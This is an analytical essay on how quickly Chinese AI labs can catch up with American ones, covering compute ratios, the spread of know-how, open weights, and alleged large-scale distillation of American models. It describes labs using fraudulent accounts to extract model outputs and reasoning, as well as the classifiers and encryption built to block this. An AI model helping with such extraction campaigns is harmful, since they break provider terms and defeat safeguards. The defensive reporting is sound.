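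That forecast assumes, however, that American labs continue their work. The Chinese trend includes whatever Chinese labs gain from new American work, and if American labs stopped, Chinese labs would no longer have new American work to learn from. The difference between five months and nine or eleven months is mostly due to how far Mythos Preview jumped above earlier models.

### Does the follower have 58 times less compute?

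The fuller model is a better check because it implies a figure for the follower's research that can be compared with real chip counts. For the follower to catch up in twelve months, Gan has to assume that its own research runs at 0.131 times the leader's pace when both have equally capable models.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. A follower moving at 0.131 times the leader's pace would therefore have 0.131², or 1.7 per cent, of the leader's compute, about 58 times less.

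Estimates of the real difference are much smaller. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the American advantage at about nine to one between the two countries and about 3.5 to one between a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research perhaps 1.9 times faster at equal capability. The follower would then move at about 0.53 times the leader's pace, which is also what Gan's square-root rule gives.

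Gan calculated catch-up times for several stronger followers, always with a six-month lag. Interpolating between those results gives the two middle rows of this table:

| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's own research, relative to leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58-fold (Gan's main case) | 0.13 | 81% | 12 months |
| 9-fold | 0.33 | About 53% | About 8.5 months |
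| 3.5-fold | 0.53 | About 25% | About 7 months |
| 2-fold | 0.71 | None | 6 months |

With a 3.5-fold compute disadvantage, the follower would take only about a month longer to catch up than its lag suggests. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months, because it would do its research with more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

The overtaking threshold, the share of its compute that the leader must put into research to stay ahead, changes even more. In Gan's main case it is 0.86 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that the leader puts in at full speed. The threshold is so low because the leader only has to match the research that the follower does on its own, and Gan's follower does very little. Against a follower with a 3.5-fold disadvantage, it is about 14 per cent.

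The square-root rule is an assumption. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, a pace of 0.131 would imply a disadvantage of less than eightfold, which is close to Parrack's ratio for the two countries. Gan would then have to recalculate the rest of the model, and the catch-up times in the table would no longer apply. Research speed also depends on more than compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the labs with the most compute probably have the best researchers too, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A Chinese lab's own research could therefore be slower than expected from its chips alone, which would bring the catch-up time closer to Gan's.

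The right ratio depends on which labs are being compared. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, so 3.5 to one understates those two labs' disadvantage. But even a tenfold disadvantage is much smaller than a 58-fold one.

### How much Chinese labs take from American ones

People who have studied distillation disagree about how much it helps. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. In the accusation, quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Anthropic said that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the harm. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues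 that America's task is largely to avoid making it easier for China to catch up, which fits the view that the follower depends heavily on the leader.

Interconnects itself is more sceptical. It accepts that the largest of these operations yielded enough material to improve a model meaningfully, but it does not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese labs achieved. It also doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit in months.

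*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Training on examples from a stronger model gives a weaker one a useful start, but the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. A rival's outputs are a poor substitute for the model's own attempts at that stage.

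If that is right, δ may be much smaller than Gan's main case requires. But distillation is only one kind of diffusion. A Chinese lab that does all its own reinforcement learning may still depend on an American discovery, because OpenAI pioneered reinforcement learning for reasoning models before Chinese labs took it up. Epoch AI also observes that many of the most notable advances came from labs with a lot of compute.

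Such cases are hard to fit into Gan's formula, which adds research and diffusion together. A lab needs compute and skilled staff to make a copied idea work. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, so even with copying they have to find out what works. If copying needs compute, a chip shortage slows diffusion as well as the follower's own research.

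A copied method may also help a lab less if it has less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains in training efficiency to two changes, the move to the Transformer design that language models now use and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so a follower with smaller runs would gain less from adopting them.

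Epoch AI's estimates give a rough way to choose between the rows of the table. Epoch guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one. It doubts that copying methods helps labs with little compute much more than it helps rivals with more compute, who can copy too. In Gan's model, a follower needs the equivalent of half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. A follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would therefore need diffusion to make up for a 4.5-fold shortage, which is within Epoch's range. A follower with 1/58 of the leader's compute would face a 29-fold shortage, which is far outside that range.

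The comparison is loose, because Epoch estimates the compute needed to train a good model, while Gan's figure is about the speed of research. Still, it suggests a diffusion share of about half and a catch-up time of eight or nine months. Twelve months looks like the upper end of the plausible range for a follower six months behind.

All these figures assume that know-how leaks gradually. A follower that stole the leader's weights could close most of the gap at once, even if its own research was slow. AI Futures Project warns that US companies' security is far too weak to withstand a foreign state, so China could obtain superhuman AI right after the US does.

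### What would settle the diffusion share

The clearest test would be a halt or sharp slowdown by all the leading American labs. Six months into a halt, a follower that had been getting 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion would have slowed by more than half, while one that had been getting 25 per cent would have slowed by only about a fifth. Nothing like this has happened yet. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, but Anthropic kept releasing stronger models, so the frontier continued to advance.

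Models that American labs haven't released offer a partial test of how much distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps Chinese labs catch up. Chinese labs can't distill a model they have no access to, though they may still learn how it works. If they match the abilities of unreleased models as quickly as those of public ones, distillation can't be contributing much. If they stall until the American model is released, distillation probably matters a great deal.

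Researchers could also measure the effect of distillation directly if labs published more about how they train their models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's capability as

k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b captures the quality of the methods and data. The study estimates k from families of models trained in the same way, then follows how b changes over time. Its main analysis leaves distilled models out. Comparing b for similar Chinese models trained with and without American outputs would show how much compute distillation replaces. The value of copied methods would be harder to isolate, because a lab can't easily train a model as if it had never heard of a rival's discovery.

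## How know-how spreads in the open

Chinese labs can learn a great deal from American ones without breaking a law or a contract. Some of this knowledge reaches them the day an American lab announces a new model, while some takes years because it spreads only when people change jobs. A US monopoly on superintelligence would be short if the knowledge needed to build it spread quickly.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

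Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that an idea works. OpenAI gave its rivals that information in September 2024, when it released o1-preview. Earlier language models answered at once, while o1 first worked through a problem in writing. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, so rivals had to work out the method themselves.

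DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online within ten weeks and released the finished R1 in January 2025. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the method. DeepSeek first trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning alone, without the human-written solutions that such models usually study (Gizmodo, *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek*). This version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length and check its own work. DeepSeek then added written examples to the reinforcement learning to make R1, and used R1's answers to train smaller models.

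R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Those sums cover the training runs but not all the research behind them. R1 may also have been an unusually easy case, because the central idea was simple and DeepSeek already had a good model to apply it to. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

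Once DeepSeek published the method, other labs didn't need to rediscover it. Zhang Chi, who joined ByteDance in early 2025, recalls in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that the team thought it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o until DeepSeek's success showed otherwise. By the time Zhang arrived, almost the whole department was trying to build a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. By his account, DeepSeek prompted this work, although o1 had been out for months.

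### A similar case in 2026

Chinese labs may have matched an American jump in hacking ability within months. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and scored 57 per cent in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot reported scores of 54 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 75 per cent for K3.1 Pro, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. If Moonshot ran the test the same way as CAISI, Z.ai almost matched Mythos Preview after four months and Moonshot passed it after about six.

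As with R1, both labs got their gains mostly by further training an existing model. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Moonshot reached its score despite removing hacking material from the training data. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

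It is harder than with R1 to tell what the Chinese labs worked out for themselves. Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 by June, so the Chinese labs could have studied its outputs as well as running their own experiments. American labs had also made further progress by October. In Moonshot's results, GPT-6 Astra scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

### Buying the same training material

Specialist companies build the environments where models practise during reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with rules for grading the model's slides. Consultants or designers may help to write these rules. For programming, a vendor may buy a company's old code, including its bugs and the fixes its engineers made. A lab can then test whether its model finds the fixes.

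American vendors sell to both US and Chinese labs, and ChinaTalk found at least nine that supply Chinese labs. China's six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cautions that this sum covers all data services and that nobody has given a separate figure for practice environments.

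Chinese labs can also learn which environments are worth buying by copying American labs' purchases. Many environments are faulty, and finding that out takes computing time, so Chinese labs reportedly buy exactly what OpenAI and Anthropic have bought. American labs may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use, but the vendor has still learned from its mistakes and can build a similar product more quickly for the next customer. Environments lose value as models improve, so vendors have reason to sell to as many labs as possible straight away.

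The US government restricts chip sales to China but so far has not seriously restricted sales of AI data. If it did, Chinese vendors could replace some of the lost supply. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that less than a year after its founding, one of them, UniPat, was discussing an investment that would value it at $2.5 billion. It also says the boom in such companies reached China about half a year after Silicon Valley. Qian considers the Chinese industry still very young compared with the American one.

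### Researchers who change employer or country

Papers usually leave out much of what an experienced researcher knows, such as which experiments failed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. All had taken their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

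Ten people can still make a large difference. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at technology giants and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One founder, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the US and returned to China in 2023. The study is also weak evidence about the secrets of frontier labs, since 40 of the 87 who stayed were professors.

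Chinese labs have trouble recruiting from the US. Qian estimates that they pay roughly an eighth of what American labs offer, though Epoch AI found only a twofold gap for junior staff after adjusting for living costs. The shortage of chips also gives researchers in China less freedom to try out ideas. Chinese labs are also small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian concludes that talent still flows from China to the US, not the reverse.

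That flow may be weakening. Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese institutions' share of the researchers sampled from the conference rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay in China. Researchers who never leave bring back no American know-how, but they strengthen Chinese labs' own research. In Gan's model, stronger research would help the follower even after the leader had stopped producing things to copy.

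### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates, from a threefold to a 60-fold fall each year.

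These rates give a rough idea of how long a shortage of compute holds a follower back. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor f each year, the follower can afford the leader's newest model after

t = ln R / ln f years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a 3.5-fold disadvantage | Wait with a 9-fold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
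| 3-fold | 14 months | 24 months |
| 10-fold | 6.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 6 months |

Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold difference between leading labs, combined with a tenfold yearly fall, gives almost exactly the present lag. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that the follower has constant compute and can use each new method immediately. The lag would be shorter if the follower bought more chips and longer if the leader kept its methods secret.

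Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the most advanced abilities fell in price fastest.

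Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A monopoly on any fixed level of ability would therefore erode quickly, while staying at the frontier would cost more and more.

Newcomers with very little compute benefit less from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a decade of progress may have made tiny training runs only 20 times more efficient, while an earlier general estimate was 22,000 times. The leading Chinese labs train at a far larger scale, so this limit matters little for them.

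### What open weights do to a monopoly

When a lab publishes a model's weights, other people can use its abilities without knowing how the lab produced them. They don't necessarily learn how to build the next model, because developers seldom release their training data or code, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains. Some Chinese labs share more than the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model and its agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

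Suppose a Chinese lab reached superintelligence a few months after an American one. Two countries would then have it, and if the Chinese lab published its weights, anyone with enough chips could run the model. To prevent that release, the US government would have to stop every close follower, because only one lab would need to publish. The lab couldn't recall the files once others had downloaded them.

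A follower's published model would not be equally useful to everyone. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. Its licence also requires companies that sell the model as a service and take in over $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Governments and large companies could run such a model, but whoever had the most chips could run the most copies.

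Chinese open models already have many users abroad. Over one year, they accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Thorbecke notes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that Cursor, an American coding start-up, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Luong adds that open releases help Chinese labs improve their models faster by letting them build on each other's work.

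A US ban on powerful open models would probably not keep them out of reach. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that another country would eventually train and publish such a model. Training a near-frontier model costs little compared with running it for many users.

### Are Chinese labs still publishing?

Moonshot promised in October 2026 to release K3.1 Pro's weights and did so in early November, with a one-line statement that it would keep advancing open intelligence. Less than two weeks later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

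Alibaba has changed course more than once on whether to publish its models' weights. It kept the weights of Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba later said it would offer open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and keep the most capable ones for paying customers. But in August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). With Qwen4-Max, it went back to selling access only.

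Money is the main reason to close a model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* explains that Chinese labs attract far less investment than American ones and need revenue from customers. But Moonshot still publishes its best models and has raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion. Thorbecke argues that Chinese labs could lose more than they gain by giving up openness. Open models bring small labs attention, let others improve on their work and make it harder for American companies to profit from their enormous spending.

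Beijing may decide for Chinese labs whether they keep releasing models openly. President Xi Jinping committed to open source in a July speech, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether that commitment will last. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

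The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports. In the meantime, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Less than three weeks after the announcement, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the proposal did not immediately end large open releases.

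If Chinese labs stopped publishing, they would learn less from each other and other countries would lose access to the newest Chinese models, but that alone would not give the US a monopoly.

### Why imitation can be hard

The history of advanced weapons suggests that a follower can know what a rival has built and still fail to copy it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying no longer saves much time or money, although many scholars had assumed that rising countries could catch up cheaply by using other people's research. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters.

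Gilli and Gilli attribute much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge, which people and organizations gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. A spy who steals a fighter jet's drawings doesn't gain the experience of the engineers who got it to fly.

AI models differ from fighters because anyone who has the weights can make a perfect copy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI abilities spread so quickly that leads disappear within months. Its evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, but percentage gaps are a poor guide to the length of a lead. R1 is better evidence because DeepSeek needed only four months to reproduce an ability whose inventor had kept the method secret.

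Training a frontier model, like building a fighter jet, seems to depend on secrets and hands-on experience. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and leading American labs have stayed secretive about their best models since. Keeping a huge group of chips working together takes practice, as does deciding which of many small improvements to combine. Interconnects expects closed labs to pull ahead partly because they can learn from what happens when customers use their tools for real work. A follower with fewer customers can't get that experience from a paper.

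The results of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro suggest that Chinese labs can reproduce some abilities much more easily than others. In Moonshot's own tests, the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves operating a computer by typing commands, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39 per cent to Opus 5.5's 61. ITHome reports that it ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions of real use.

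How well the comparison with fighters applies to superintelligence depends on where the decisive progress comes from. Thousands of small, unpublished improvements would be hard to copy, but a single powerful idea could spread as quickly as reinforcement learning did after o1. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains in training efficiency it measured to two large changes, which makes the second case more likely. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both ideas. A lab that made an equally important discovery today would probably keep it secret, and its rivals might know little except that it worked.

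## Training on a rival's outputs

A lab that keeps its methods secret usually still sells access to its models, so rivals can distill them by training on their outputs. Rivals can't do this with a model that the lab keeps to itself. Distillation probably helps a follower most with skills it has barely begun to train. American labs and security agencies accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models on a huge scale.

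### What one model can learn from another

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those answers word by word. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates that a typical set has about a million tasks and finds that good tasks are often harder to get than good answers.

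A student model learns the teacher model's habits of phrasing along with its knowledge. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude.

Worked solutions are much more useful as training data than bare answers. A student model that sees only the answer 42 learns little about solving the next problem. Transcripts of a reasoning model's thinking show how it splits up a problem, uses a tool or corrects a mistake.

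Training on a rival's outputs helps most where the student model has little training of its own. Lambert's example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could use an American model's solutions to get started, but would still have much work to do. In February 2026 Interconnects described Claude's skill at long tasks with software tools as especially worth copying, because no other model quite matched it.

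Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a lab that has copied a million answers from a rival's model still has to do it.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. In Alibaba's tests on its own Qwen3 models, a student trained this way scored 74.4 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, against 55 per cent for one trained to copy finished answers. The method used a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. But Alibaba owned the teacher, whereas a lab that uses a rival's model has to pay for every answer and can't see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models this way, because they couldn't afford it and the grades would be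 too unreliable to help much.

Researchers who build open reasoning models have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller teacher often works better. A student model can also overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Interconnects credits much of that lead to distillation from Opus inside the company.

A follower can start copying a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale. When Anthropic released a model while MiniMax was collecting outputs from Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Training on the answers takes longer. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, which Lambert thinks was too soon for Fable to have had much effect on K3. But US agencies list Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled for its Kimi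 models. Both claims could be true if Moonshot used Fable only in the last weeks of training.

### The American accusations

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. In February 2026, it told a US House committee in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, as reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI also said in the letter that Chinese labs had moved beyond collecting reasoning transcripts and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

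Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and a response. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. It based the accusations on its records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

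By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, and its counts had grown more than tenfold (Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
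| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

The labs used many of these exchanges for purposes other than producing training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, saving at least some of the answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Besides training on Claude's answers, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software and research new model designs.

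The US government made its own accusations. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by actors based mostly in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint notice naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

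CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled, and said DeepSeek had used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. They believe that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

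OpenAI followed on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless and without legal basis. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Chinese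 embassy had already called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Moonshot denies that it developed its models through distillation and credits Kimi K3's results to changes in its own design. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

The charge of a double standard has some force, because writers, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The Chinese commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" to lump together breaking a contract, creating fake accounts and secretly forwarding customers' requests. It also claims that Anthropic wants US law to ban training on another model's outputs, which would otherwise be a commercial dispute.

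The same commentary calls Chinese founders technically clever but politically foolish for giving their rivals such evidence. It also warns that a blanket ban on distillation would cut Chinese labs off from a way of catching up, which would be a minor concern if they hardly used it.

Outsiders can't check most of the American evidence, because the companies have not published their server logs or account records. But Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Together with the separate reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, this makes it very likely that several Chinese labs distill American models, though it doesn't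 show how much they gain.

### How much of the progress comes from distillation

Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. In its own distillation experiments, it reports significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. The gains sometimes spread to subjects that the copied answers barely covered, including biology and hacking. These experiments are the most direct evidence for Anthropic's claim, but Anthropic doesn't say in its September report how large the gains were or how many months of work they would save.

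ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if they couldn't closely follow American ones. The difference of about seven months covers every kind of diffusion, so if the estimate is right, distillation alone accounts for less than that.

On the sceptical side, Interconnects tried to estimate how much text the February campaigns had produced. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is a large amount compared with the 20 billion or so tokens of this kind of training material that Olmo 3 used. But Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

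The September figures weaken the part of this argument that relies on the numbers being small. Under the same assumption about length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges in two weeks of July were about 80 times the number Anthropic had reported for it in February. But Interconnects also warned that quantity is a crude measure, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of this text they trained on.

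Lambert's better argument is that imitation now contributes a smaller share of a model's skill because labs have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Lambert also points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. Chinese labs could replace some American teacher models with Chinese ones, though only for skills that the open models already have.

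Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate copying from a lab's own work. A US government testing centre judged it the best open-weight model at hacking to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai wrote its own hacking challenges and collected solutions from another American lab's best model. Z.ai had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking spoiled the results.

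Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public and saw no attempts to distill it. If Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 is right, Z.ai could still learn hacking skills from a model that another company was selling.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation, and it has remained one of China's main AI companies, so a Chinese lab can evidently compete without distilling American models. But the Chinese models that have come closest to the American frontier in 2026 are mostly from labs that Anthropic accuses. The comparison is too rough to measure how much distillation helps, because ByteDance differs from those labs in many other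 ways.

No Chinese lab has published a controlled experiment on how much distillation helps. Such an experiment would train two copies of a model with the same compute, one with outputs from American models and one without, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. The official disclosures don't measure distillation's contribution either, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. It seems reasonable to guess that distillation saves the Chinese labs a few months overall, with more saved in skills that are new to them and very little in mathematics, where they have almost caught up.

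### Hiding the reasoning

American labs have mainly tried to protect their models' reasoning transcripts. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Some of these defences limit where reasoning transcripts can be reused. According to Anthropic's help pages, transcripts from its newest models are encrypted, and only the account that created one, or a linked account, can have Claude read it again.

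Anthropic also trained two classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning. The company says they are roughly as robust as its safeguards against bioweapons and raise false alarms in fewer than one case in 1,000, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting, and now charges for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

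These defences have also led Anthropic to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune. Some honest customers had to adapt their software, and a few will pay for requests that the classifiers block by mistake.

Anthropic measured the 90 to 99 per cent reduction itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure doesn't show whether the distillers have gone to other companies. Some apparently have. The Information reported that after Anthropic tightened its defences, DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report rests on anonymous sources, and neither lab has confirmed it. Reuters reported that Moonshot later began using models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become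 harder to distill.

The defences appear to be slowing the Chinese labs. DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but Reuters found that training was taking longer than expected, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking distillation more effectively. The release may now slip to 2027.

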